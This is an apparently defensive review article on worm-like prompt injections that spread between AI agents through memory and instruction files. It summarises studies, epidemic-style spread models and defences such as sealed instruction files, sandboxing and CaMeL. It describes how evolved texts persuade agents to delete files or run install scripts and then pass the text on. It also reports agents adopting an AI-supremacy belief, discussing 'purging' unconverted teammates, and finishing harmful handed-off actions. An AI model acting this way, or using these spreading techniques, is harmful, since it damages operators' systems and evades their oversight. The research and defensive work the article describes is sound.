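The AgentWorm experiments spread a technical procedure. Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would also pass on a belief or goal because another agent had persuaded them. To find persuasive text, they had a model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite candidate prompts over several generations and kept the ones that spread best.

In one setting, six coding agents shared a workspace and a queue of programming tasks. One agent was infected from the start through its system prompt and could only message the others, each of which kept a MEMORY.md file. After 30 turns, the experimenters warned these agents that their context was about to be wiped and gave them one more turn to write down what mattered. A judge model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3 for how far it promoted the planted idea, and only a 3 counted as infection. The warning probably raised the count, since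 it prompted agents to record whatever they had just been discussing.

Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread among almost all the models. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 rejected it. Some infected Gemini agents wrote scripts to keep their slogans in place and discussed "purging" teammates who had not converted. Seriously harmful actions were rare. Adoption was low when the infected agent could reach only one teammate and relied on it to tell the rest.

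The other setting was a chain of pairs. Two agents, each on its own machine, could exchange messages for ten turns. The experimenters then wiped the agents' contexts, leaving only their files. An agent counted as infected if its files contained both the idea and directions likely to make it spread the idea when it next ran. Each newly infected agent was then paired with fresh ones.

Ideas tended to change as they passed from one agent to another. One message about American dominance later became a message about the agents' dependence on the Linux machines they ran on, and it spread just as well. The agents tended to avoid overwriting OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, so the idea blended with the helpful character that the file describes, and each agent reworded it in more agreeable terms. Mostly, only texts with instructions to copy them word for word kept their meaning after being passed on many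 times.

The researchers also evolved texts that made agents advertise a cryptocurrency in a file, secretly tag a programmer's work, delete files from a home directory or run an unknown install script. All four spread among both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at rates that barely fell from hop to hop. A text meant to steal secrets never spread on Haiku 4.5. The texts that spread presented the action as useful, for example by describing the deletion of someone's files as tidying a shared machine.

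Resistance varied widely by model. Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow the text even when it was in its own SOUL.md, then removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was blank. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team but was about as susceptible to these action texts as Haiku 4.5. A model that refuses an extreme ideology can therefore still accept a chore that comes with instructions to pass it on.

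For someone deciding which files to protect, the most useful result is a comparison of where infected agents kept the text.

| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Never tried to spread it | Next agent resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, loaded at every start | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| An ordinary file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

SOUL.md's advantage comes mostly from the software showing that file to the model every time. After waking, an agent with the text in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it, and so never raised the subject. When agents did try, they succeeded about 71% of the time with SOUL.md and 55% with an ordinary file.

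Agents with a blank SOUL.md and no work to do were the easiest to infect. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents focused on the work and didn't pass the text on. Telling agents they were on a social network made them more suspicious.

That suspicion may help explain why Papadopoulos and colleagues found no successful outbreak on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. They found about 2,000 posts in which some 400 accounts tried to spread something of this kind. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the traffic. Some other agents reposted the message, but the reposts stopped when the seven accounts stopped posting.

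### A one-paragraph warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues also added a short paragraph to the default SOUL.md. It says that some agents carry ideas that try to spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass it on to the next agent is a sign of such an idea. It tells the agent to refuse and help stop the spread. The paragraph was a model's unrefined first draft.

The warning stopped all four action texts, and the warned agent often persuaded the infected one to clean its own SOUL.md. The researchers then ran the evolutionary search against the warning on Haiku 4.5, for 15 generations and more than 150 texts. The model that rewrote the texts could read the failed conversations. No text got beyond one hop, and the best of the re-evolved cryptocurrency texts got that far about 5% of the time.

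This seems to conflict with the results for the strictest warning in *AgentWorm*, which still let through 37% of attacks. The wording may explain some of the difference. AgentWorm's warning told agents not to change their configuration because of untrusted content, which requires them to recognise the content as untrusted. The Mind Viruses warning specifically warned about requests to pass something on, and nearly every text from the evolutionary search needed such a request to spread. The models also differed, and AgentWorm could use skills and web pages as well as conversation. Nobody has tested the Mind Viruses warning against AgentWorm.

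The paragraph takes almost no effort to add, so an operator may as well use it, but it has an obvious gap. The hidden note in OpenAI's email case contained nothing about spreading, so an agent watching for requests to spread an idea might see nothing wrong with it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the present risk limited for several reasons besides the warning. A working text takes effort to produce and may fail on another model. Harmful texts also have to overcome a model's safety training, which developers keep improving. Attackers often have an easier option, too. On a social network, anyone can flood the site with posts, and when agents share a machine, compromising one may be enough. The researchers expect the risk to grow if companies give important permissions to agents that outsiders can reach only through other agents.

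### Text that waits

An infection can also sit in a file until a timer brings it back. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, from May 2026, treats the carrier write and the later re-entry as the first two steps of a sequence that ends in a risky action:

$$W(f, t_1) \rightarrow R(f, t_2) \rightarrow A(t_3), \qquad t_1 < t_2 < t_3$$

In step *W*, attacker-influenced text is written to a file *f*. In step *R*, the model reads the file. In step *A*, it takes a risky action, such as messaging another agent or changing a configuration. Days may pass between steps, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time will not connect them.

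The worm in this study tended to use "heartbeat" files, lists of pending work that the software reads on a schedule. The worm's text therefore returns without anyone sending the agent anything. If the scheduled turn also posts to a shared channel, the agents there read the post and may write it into their own files.

To find such files, the researchers wrote a program that traces, in an agent framework's source code, every path from a stored file to the model's context. In three open-source frameworks, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes, it found 31 files that an agent could write to and that would later reach the model. The frameworks presented 26 of them as part of the user's turn and five as part of the system prompt. Attacks through the user's turn worked better, though the paper gives the results only as "High" and "Lower". This is consistent with the SOUL.md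 result in Mind Viruses, which compared the system prompt with a file that the agent might never open, whereas all 31 of these files reach the model.

The worm completed three-hop chains within each framework and across frameworks, with no human involvement after the first message. It succeeded in 100% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both old models by 2026, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials. Disabling messaging alone stopped the infection from spreading but let it persist. When only file writing was disabled, the infection did not persist, but it could still spread.

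The researchers' defence, RTW-A, breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of file:

- The software seals fixed instruction files, so that only an administrator can change them.
- New memories go into a holding area. An entry reaches trusted memory only if it fits a set format, comes from an allowed source, carries little authority and has an expiry date. Free-form instructions for the future fail this test.
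- If the agent has written suspect text to an ordinary file, the software won't show that file to a model that still has risky permissions. The file's history has to match $R^{*}\,W^{*}$, meaning any number of reads followed by any number of suspect writes, with no read after such a write. A conventional program may still check the file if it returns only something limited, such as an error code.
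- After the model reads outside text that it can't avoid, such as an email, the software blocks risky actions or asks for approval. This lasts until something other than the model clears the text or resets the context.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proves that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules. The proof assumes that the software controls every relevant read and risky action, keeps its labels between sessions and starts from a clean state. It also assumes that the software denies the risky action, but the defence as described may let a person approve it. A person who approves requests out of habit could then let a worm complete the sequence.

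In tests on one framework, RTW-A blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated, and they report that normal work continued. The purchasing agent would be a harder case because it reads suppliers' text all day. Almost every message or order it sends would need an approval, a trusted check of what it had read, or a fresh context.

### When the text is already in the file

Gadgil and colleagues planted hostile text in files themselves and did not study how it gets there. They built the workspace of a fictional software engineer, hid one malicious rule in it and gave an agent an ordinary task. The rule told the agent to add code that prints the user's private key, to install an outdated package with known security holes, or to recommend a particular credit card. They tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each with two models, and ran every combination ten times.

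The average success rate ranged from 23% with GPT-5.2 to 63% with Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never added the code for printing the key, but they installed the bad package in 90% and 80% of trials, respectively. GPT-5.5 recommended the card every time, while Opus 4.7 never did. As in Mind Viruses, a rule was more likely to succeed if it looked like routine work or an ordinary preference.

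An agent that recognises a planted rule may still leave it in place. Opus 4.7 typically called the credit card rule a likely injection, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. In sequences where the same attack came up twice, planted rules of all kinds were still there at the end 97% of the time with Opus 4.7. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were more likely to edit, and usually deleted the rule about the private key. A later session on a weaker model could obey a rule that was left in place, so an operator should read an agent's warnings even when its answer is fine.

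Planted text can also spread to other files. GPT-5.2 rarely installed the package, but in one case it copied the instruction from a preferences file into AGENTS.md, where it had more authority. Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second sessions, apparently because the first session had left an example in the project. Searching only the original file would miss both the copied instruction and the example code.

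The simplest check is to compare each instruction file with the last version that a person approved, especially after the agent has dealt with outsiders. In the purchasing agent's AGENTS.md, a new start-up step that fetches something from the web needs an explanation, as does a rule that applies to every message or new document. Many of the texts in Mind Viruses also dwelt on surviving memory loss or described themselves as "protocols". That style is a useful clue when it appears, but it is how models write whenever someone asks them for self-spreading text, and a human attacker may not use it.

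Outgoing traffic can also reveal an infection. In the main experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infected assistants sent the documents they wrote to the attacker's server, which returned them with a clean copy of the attack inside. An unfamiliar address that receives a file after every writing task is worth investigating. The study also tested an off-the-shelf classifier that checks whether an instruction seems to come from someone other than the user before the assistant saves it as a memory. The classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged four of 24 harmless ones.

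### Why the studies disagree about severity

The studies give very different impressions of the risk. AgentWorm succeeded in 63% of trials, while Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk limited. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to use outside content to make an agent overwrite its own memory files, but they base this on early attempts and give no figures for them.

Model choice explains much of the variation in results. AgentWorm's success rate ranged from 40% to 84% across five models, none of them from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Mind Viruses mainly used models from those companies, and its results ranged from easy infection to complete immunity. Both studies tested DeepSeek V3.2. Most of AgentWorm's attacks on it succeeded, and it also adopted AI supremacy in Mind Viruses' coding team.

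Default settings matter at least as much. AgentWorm's high infection rates came from a version of OpenClaw that let agents rewrite their own instructions, and one setting reduced those rates to zero. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also kept OpenClaw's defaults, which let an assistant save memories unchecked and contact any public server. In its simulations, the attack reached 60% to 100% of the 30 assistants and travelled up to eight hops. Without the attacker's server to restore the text, a single poisoned document fully infected 21% of assistants in the smaller groups. That test used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the lack of a server may not account for the whole difference.

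Idle agents probably inflated the results in *Mind Viruses*, where an agent in the chain woke with little to do except talk to its partner. The test channel in *AgentWorm* was also quieter than a real one, and the researchers expect the attack to spread more slowly in practice. But the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* only carried out their users' requests, and the attack spread through those requests. Keeping agents busy therefore doesn't protect them when their work consists of reading and writing shared documents.

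The studies also differ in how hard the attackers tried. *Share-Borne AI Virus* developed a separate attack for each model, which took 109 test jobs for the easiest model and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, though Luna had looked about as resistant at that point. They did not try the strongest models available. Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved 150 texts against their warning. A text is not the same unit as a job, but the comparison suggests that a more determined attacker might get past the warning.

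Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in set-up. AgentWorm's figures are the closer guide for an agent with editable instructions, default permissions and a compliant model, while the more reassuring conclusion of Mind Viruses better fits an agent with read-only instruction files and a resistant model. Whether an outbreak could happen in either case also depends on how many other agents each infected agent reaches.

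## Estimating whether an infection will spread

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) gives the usual definition of its starting value: the average number of new infections that one infectious person causes in a group where everyone is still susceptible. For agents, the simplest estimate is

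$$R = k \times p$$

where *k* is the number of uninfected agents that an infected agent contacts, and *p* is the chance that each contact infects. If R is 2, one infected agent leads to two more, then four, then eight. If R is 0.5, each round of infections is on average half the size of the last, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average of only two before it dies out.

### A worked example

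Papadopoulos and colleagues give the rule of thumb, for their chains of paired agents, that R exceeds one when an infected agent contacts more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance that a contact causes infection. They report infection rates of 55% for text kept in SOUL.md and 17% for text in an ordinary file.

| Contacts per infected agent | R at 55% | R at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
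| 2 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 3.30 | 1.02 |

Two contacts are therefore enough to sustain spread through SOUL.md, while spread through ordinary files requires six. The purchasing agent has two contacts before it messages any supplier, because the finance and warehouse agents read its summaries.

Making SOUL.md read-only should help, but the 17% is a weak guide to how much. It comes from the minority of infected agents that chose an ordinary file, in an experiment where all of them could have written to SOUL.md. Nobody blocked those writes and measured the result. An attacker who knew about the block could also write text that targets ordinary files.

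The calculation assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and that *p* stays the same from hop to hop. It also leaves out recovery. An infected agent that nobody cleans keeps meeting others, so even at 17% it will eventually infect more than one. The number of contacts is therefore meaningful only over a fixed period, such as the time until the next clean-up.

An R above one doesn't guarantee an outbreak either, although *AgentWorm* states that it does. If each infected agent has exactly two contacts and a 55% chance of infecting each, about two-thirds of introductions die out by chance, most of them early, but an attacker can try again.

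### Infection and recovery in Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) added recovery to the calculation. The paper simulated agents that could read images and chatted in random pairs. Each agent kept an album of recent images. In every round, one agent in each pair picked an image from its album and sent it with a question to the other, which answered and added the image to its own album. The attack was a single image, altered so that agents would pick it whatever they were discussing and would produce a harmful sentence chosen by the attacker.

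Let *c* be the share of agents carrying the image, *β* the chance that an infected questioner infects an uninfected answerer, and *γ* the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. There are half as many chats as agents, and the chance that a chat pairs an infected questioner with an uninfected answerer is *c*(1 − *c*). This gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

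Early on, *c* is tiny and 1 − *c* is close to one, so the right-hand side is roughly *c*(*β*/2 − *γ*). The infection grows if *β* > 2*γ* and otherwise dies out. If it grows, it levels off where new infections balance recoveries. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the long-run infected share:

$$c^{*} = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

With *β* at 0.8 and *γ* at 0.1, three-quarters of the agents end up infected. Raising *γ* to 0.4 ends the outbreak. This is the same threshold as before, written differently. An infected agent stays infected for an average of 1/*γ* rounds and asks the question in half of them, so R = *β*/(2*γ*).

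In the largest simulation, the image reached almost all of one million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's abstract and opening figure describe an attack that starts with one agent, but for this run the researchers planted the image in 1,024 agents to save computing time. By their formula, starting from one would have taken at least 14 more rounds. The spread would still be fast, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the population.

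These are 2024 results on LLaVA-1.5, a small and now old image-reading model, and they depended on the specially altered image. Ordinary injections, whether in text or written into a picture, infected no agents. Recovery meant only that newer images pushed the bad one out of the album. Shortening the album from ten images to two slowed the spread but didn't stop it. The share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%.

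Gu and colleagues left finding a practical defence as an open problem. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) reports a defence that kept infection at zero for 64 rounds on four image-reading models, including LLaVA-1.5. An earlier defence, Cowpox, had only slowed the attack.

*AgentWorm* applied a similar model to an imagined population of 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Its headline figure of 4.2 is the 84% success rate on Minimax-M2.5 multiplied by an assumed five contacts. The figure counts new infections per cycle of interaction, not over the whole time an agent stays infected, so it isn't comparable with the values of R above. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95% to 97% of the population would end up infected, depending on the language model. Cleaning half would reduce that to 37% to 58%. Cleaning half would end the outbreak if there were one contact per cycle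 instead of five and the success rate were the average across language models.

The paper's formulas imply that cleaning alone can prevent an outbreak, although the paper concludes that it cannot. At five contacts, cleaning more than 81% per cycle would stop the worm on Minimax-M2.5, and 67% would be enough on Kimi-K2.5. Few operators could clean that fast, so the practical advice to stop the worm from persisting still holds.

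### When the first failure is an accident

An outbreak may occur without an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) responds to reports that OpenAI agents on separate tasks had coordinated through unauthorised message boards. In one incident, an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, outside investigators found about 1,200 participants on a board and about 700 agents involved in the attack.

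The study, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, separates three processes. In "mutation", an agent adopts a forbidden strategy without having received it from another. In "contagion", a second agent receives the strategy and follows it. In "recovery", an affected agent corrects itself, or someone isolates or resets it. If each decision has a chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of at least one mutation in *M* independent decisions is

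$$1 - (1-p)^{M}$$

If a strategy has a one-in-a-million chance of arising by mutation at each decision, it has a 63% chance of arising at least once in a million decisions. Whether it then spreads depends on R. For identical agents, R is the number of times an affected agent hands on its work before recovering, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the strategy. This is *k* × *p* again, except that recovery now limits *k*. Making mutations rarer reduces the number of outbreaks that start but does not slow one that has started.

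The researchers built 20 scenarios, such as releasing software or handling a refund, to measure how readily a recipient goes along with harmful work. In each, the agent had two tools for inspecting the situation, one harmful action and one safe action. Every model faced each scenario three times, as a legitimate task, a direct malicious request and a handoff. For the handoff, a modified Qwen model with weakened safeguards had begun the harmful job and stopped just before taking the harmful action. The tested model received that history as if it were its own earlier work, with the single instruction "Continue". A protected log recorded whether it took the harmful action.

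| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that refuses a harmful request may therefore still finish the same job for someone else. The unfinished action seems to matter most. When the researchers cut the history off at three earlier points, DeepSeek did no harm at any of them, often because it did nothing. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in six of 22 cases where the cut history ended in a complete action, and in none of the 38 where the history broke off during text or reasoning.

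Wu and colleagues also examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, looking for unintended channels between runs that were supposed to be separate. In one, mini-SWE-agent, two containers joined the same default network, and the researchers passed three fresh test messages from one to the other. Disconnecting the receiver from the network closed the channel.

The 40–95% from the handoff test is not a valid estimate of *p*, because the experimenters forced the history on each model and recorded harmful actions, not whether the model passed the strategy on. They did not measure contact rates, recovery or R, and no outbreak occurred. The 0% on legitimate tasks is also uncertain, since no failures in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The study is, however, good evidence that a model's behaviour on clean tasks is a poor predictor of its behaviour after exposure.

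### How the shape of the network matters

The assumption of equal contacts is the easiest to break. On a forum where every agent reads every post, *k* is the number of agents other than the author. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security study of trading systems built on language models, calculates that such a forum passes the threshold at just over ten agents, even with the most resistant model it considers. Making agents ten times more resistant does not reduce the spread if the audience also grows tenfold.

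That calculation treats each hop as independent, however, and a large audience may also lower *p*. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on a local copy of the agent social network Moltbook, but it failed to produce a text that spread. The agents were again suspicious, unrelated posts competed for attention, and reposts were too diluted to infect other agents. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding an install script that overwrote SOUL.md directly, which gave the next agent an exact copy.

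*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured R by tracing who infected whom in 12 simulations of 30 assistants that shared documents. Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps infected an average of 1.3 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 2.1 (Kimi-K2.6) others. For those infected in the next 15 steps, the average fell to between 0.4 and 0.9 because fewer uninfected assistants remained. Each early average is based on only 19 to 30 infections. Kimi was one of the two more resistant models in the main tests, and its early average was the highest here mostly because one assistant infected 19 others.

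Averages like these hide how unevenly the infection spread. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their simulation. An assistant's connections affected how many others it could infect once infected, but made little difference to whether it became infected. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected and 92% of the rest became infected.

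Growth was also steady rather than exponential, at about one new infection every two time steps, because the attack could spread only when people exchanged files. A clean assistant that read an infected document usually adopted the goal (69% of the time with Luna, 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro), but only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected.

In the study's 36 smaller groups, however, neither group size nor the density of connections predicted how far the attack spread. Every group had a path from the first assistant to all the others, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when an operator cuts a network into separate parts. The coding teams in *Mind Viruses* are better evidence, since few agents adopted the idea when it had to pass through a single teammate.

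### Mixed models and changing text

Different models need separate infection rates. Suppose each infected purchasing agent infects two finance agents on average, and each infected finance agent infects 0.6 purchasing agents, but neither kind infects its own. Testing either kind alone would show no spread, but when the two interact, each infected purchasing agent leads to 1.2 more through the finance agents, so the infection grows. For larger mixtures, Wu and colleagues put the rates for every pair of types in a table and take R to be its largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections multiply per generation once the mix of types has settled. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* uses the same method with invented values, and points out that a defender can bring R below one without reducing every rate to zero.

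Using a variety of models helps when some of them resist infection. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused to pass on the texts in *Mind Viruses*, would end any chain that reached it. But variety is weak protection against an attacker who prepares for it. Gu and colleagues tuned one image to two models at once, and it infected almost all the agents in a population split evenly between them. *Contagion Networks* (2026) found that preferences spread more readily among mixed model families than along chains of a single model. That study used four random seeds and tracked preferences among AI evaluators, not attacks, so it justifies caution about relying on variety, but no stronger conclusion.

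The text itself changes too, and *p* changes with it. In *AgentWorm*, once a chain was under way, each further hop succeeded 96% of the time through skills but 74% through direct messages. At those rates, 66% of skill chains and 5% of direct-message chains would still be spreading after ten hops. In the version of *Share-Borne AI Virus* without the attacker's server, the attack failed to spread mainly because assistants that held it in memory left it out of documents they wrote. They omitted it from 32% of documents at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, though the later figures come from few documents. An estimate of R from the first hop would be far too high.

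Drift doesn't always slow an infection, as some altered ideas in *Mind Viruses* showed. An operator therefore needs to know whether a reported rate refers to the attacker's payload or to any text that gets copied. Harmful payloads usually spread less far. When *Share-Borne AI Virus* used only goals that would damage security, the share of Luna chains reaching a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8%.

### Where the comparison with disease holds

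The threshold is the most useful idea to borrow from epidemiology because it lets a defender compare measures that look unrelated. Halving the number of agents that read a shared folder lowers R as much as halving each agent's chance of infection. The threshold also gives the share of agents that need protection, 1 − 1/R. If each infected agent has five contacts and a 55% chance of infecting each one, R is 2.75, and making about 64% of agents immune would stop the spread, provided that agents mix at random. If they don't, first protecting the agents whose output is most widely read should achieve more.

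Epidemic curves can also describe an outbreak after the fact. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted the rates of a spread model to recorded attacks on teams of five agents, arranged as a star, a chain or a fully connected group. Started from the first observed round, the model roughly reproduced the course of adoption in those same recordings, which doesn't test whether it could have forecast the spread.

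Forecasts of how many agents an infection will reach in a real network, and how fast, are much less reliable. Nobody has measured *k* for agents in ordinary use, and *p* can change overnight for thousands of agents when a provider updates the model they share. Unlike pathogens, attackers also deliberately rewrite texts that fail.

Infection among AI agents differs from disease most in how recovery works. In the standard model of an epidemic with lasting immunity, the infection always dies out. A cleaned agent gains no immunity and can catch the same infection again from an old file. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections. In another, a line of infection stalled for 23 steps and then resumed. This is closer to disease spread by contaminated water than by coughing, and a count of infected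 agents that leaves out infected documents will make an outbreak look finished too early.

An operator can at least measure *k* by having each agent write a unique, harmless string into its normal output. A search of the other agents' contexts a week later will show how many of them read each string, including any that nobody knew were connected.

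## Limiting what the receiving system can do

Anyone running an agent that deals with unknown parties should decide what the agent is allowed to do before deciding how to check what it reads. Some hostile text will get past any check, and the harm it causes will then depend on what the agent can do.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that checks miss so much because well-developed attacks read like the stories a con artist tells an employee, and detecting them is the same problem as detecting lies. In one 2025 attack on ChatGPT, an email posed as a follow-up to a staff meeting and asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". It worked in half of the test runs. OpenAI borrows its remedy from customer service, where companies expect some callers to deceive their staff, so they cap the refund any one employee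 can give.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when repeated, and a supplier's agent can easily send a hundred messages. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in which attacks on a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests asking for each agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before a person or another system has to make a decision. Suppose the purchasing agent may place orders of up to €500 without approval. With no limit on the number of orders, a compromised agent could place 200 €500 orders in a night and spend €100,000 within the rules. The ordering system therefore also needs to enforce a daily spending cap, which the compromised agent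 can't change.

### Six basic limits

The first choice is where the agent runs. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a separate machine or a container, that limits what code or an agent can reach. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's claude.ai runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's files. Claude Code works on developers' own machines, so Anthropic uses the operating system to stop it from writing files outside the project folder. The purchasing agent could run in a container that holds only the day's working files and is deleted after each session, the arrangement that stopped AgentWorm. The drawback is that someone must decide which files to keep. Any test run of the supplier's connector script needs a separate sandbox.

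Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default, and an operator can then list the addresses an agent needs. For the purchasing agent, these might be the ordering system, the model provider and a mail gateway. Such a list stops the agent from sending files to an unfamiliar server, as the infected assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* did, but not from telling a supplier the company's maximum price, because writing to suppliers is part of its job. Each new address also has to be requested, which causes a delay.

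Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give the agent access to other systems. OpenAI recommends storing them outside the agent's context and using short-lived ones that each work for a single task and resource. A token for drafting today's orders, for example, should not open the payroll system. InfoQ's report on GitHub's agentic workflows (2026) explains that agents on shared machines can often read configuration files and environment variables, where developers commonly keep keys, so an injection could make the agent reveal them. Restricting tokens in this way takes engineering work, and a token that expires too early interrupts a long job.

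Instruction files should be read-only to the agent, as they are under the RTW-A defence. The agent can still propose changes for an administrator to make. This is less convenient for the company, because the agent can no longer update the instructions itself when, for example, a warehouse changes its hours, but such facts can go into a memory file with less authority.

The memory file itself needs to be divided by supplier. If the software loads notes about a supplier only when the agent deals with that supplier, hostile text from one firm can't influence a negotiation with another. OpenAI advises isolating stored context this way, although its guide contains no measurements. The agent then can't compare suppliers from its notes, but a table of prices and delivery dates, with no free-text fields, would restore most of that ability.

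Human approval is the last of the six and takes the most attention. It suits actions that commit the company or that nobody can undo. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The renewal is a new contract that no one asked the agent to sign, but a payment limit alone would not catch this, because the vendor and the amount are both within the agent's limits.

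Approval works badly when requests are frequent. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. It warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve, although the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic's sandbox cut requests by 84%, because actions inside the boundary no longer needed a person's approval. The firmer limits should therefore come first, so that people have fewer and more serious decisions to make. Each request should show the proposed effect, the affected record and the destination, because a reviewer can't judge a request that only asks permission to "use email".

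### Patterns that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Even with all six limits in place, the model that reads a supplier's message still chooses what to do next. A stricter approach separates reading the message from choosing the action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six design patterns, each of which takes away some of the agent's freedom.

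| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before reading outside text | Change the contents of a step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, which other software combines | Distort the value for that one document |
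| Dual LLM | One model plans and a second, without tools, reads | Distort what the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a full program before the reading starts | Distort the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the original request once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query itself |

Map-reduce works well for comparing suppliers' offers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to a tool that recommends products from customer reviews. One isolated model reads each review and marks it against fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and ordinary code adds up the marks. A hostile review can still praise its own product falsely, as any dishonest review could, but it can't damage another product's score. The purchasing agent could likewise use one isolated model per price list, each returning only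 a part number, a price and a delivery time.

The patterns work because they restrict the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for specific jobs. A company that wants its purchasing agent to handle anything a supplier might raise can't have the full protection of any of these patterns.

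### The quarantined reader and the planner

Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023) proposes dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and controls the tools. A quarantined model, the reader, handles outside text and has no tools. The planner never sees the reader's output. It refers to that output by a label such as "email-summary-1", and conventional software replaces the label with the real text before the text is displayed or sent.

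In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding a gap in the pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. A hostile line in the notes makes the reader return the attacker's address. Every step of the plan is the one the user wanted, but the document goes to the wrong person. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the reader copies private notes into a reply and the plan then sends it. A reader should therefore receive only the material it needs to answer the question.

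CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' answer, follows each piece of data through the whole task. The planner turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. If a buyer asks for 200 units of part 4471 from supplier 118, provided the new price is lower than the current one, the program might look like this:

```
offer = read_attachment("price list")
price = ask_reader("Unit price of part 4471", offer, returns=number)
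if price < current_price("4471"):
    place_order(supplier=118, part="4471", quantity=200)
```

The planner writes all four lines before the reader opens the price list. A hidden instruction in the list can reach only the reader, which must return a number, so the instruction can't add an order or a message.

A special interpreter then runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Here `price` inherits the supplier's tag from `offer`, while only the company may read the current price. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's policies. One policy might require the supplier and quantity in an order to come from the buyer or the company's own records. Another might forbid sending company-only values to a supplier. If a call breaks a policy,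 the software can block it or ask a person.

The supplier can still quote a false price and so cause an order the buyer would not have wanted. No data-tracking system can detect such a lie. But the supplier can only cause an order that the program already contained, and the company can check the invoice against the quoted price before paying.

### What CaMeL costs and where it leaks

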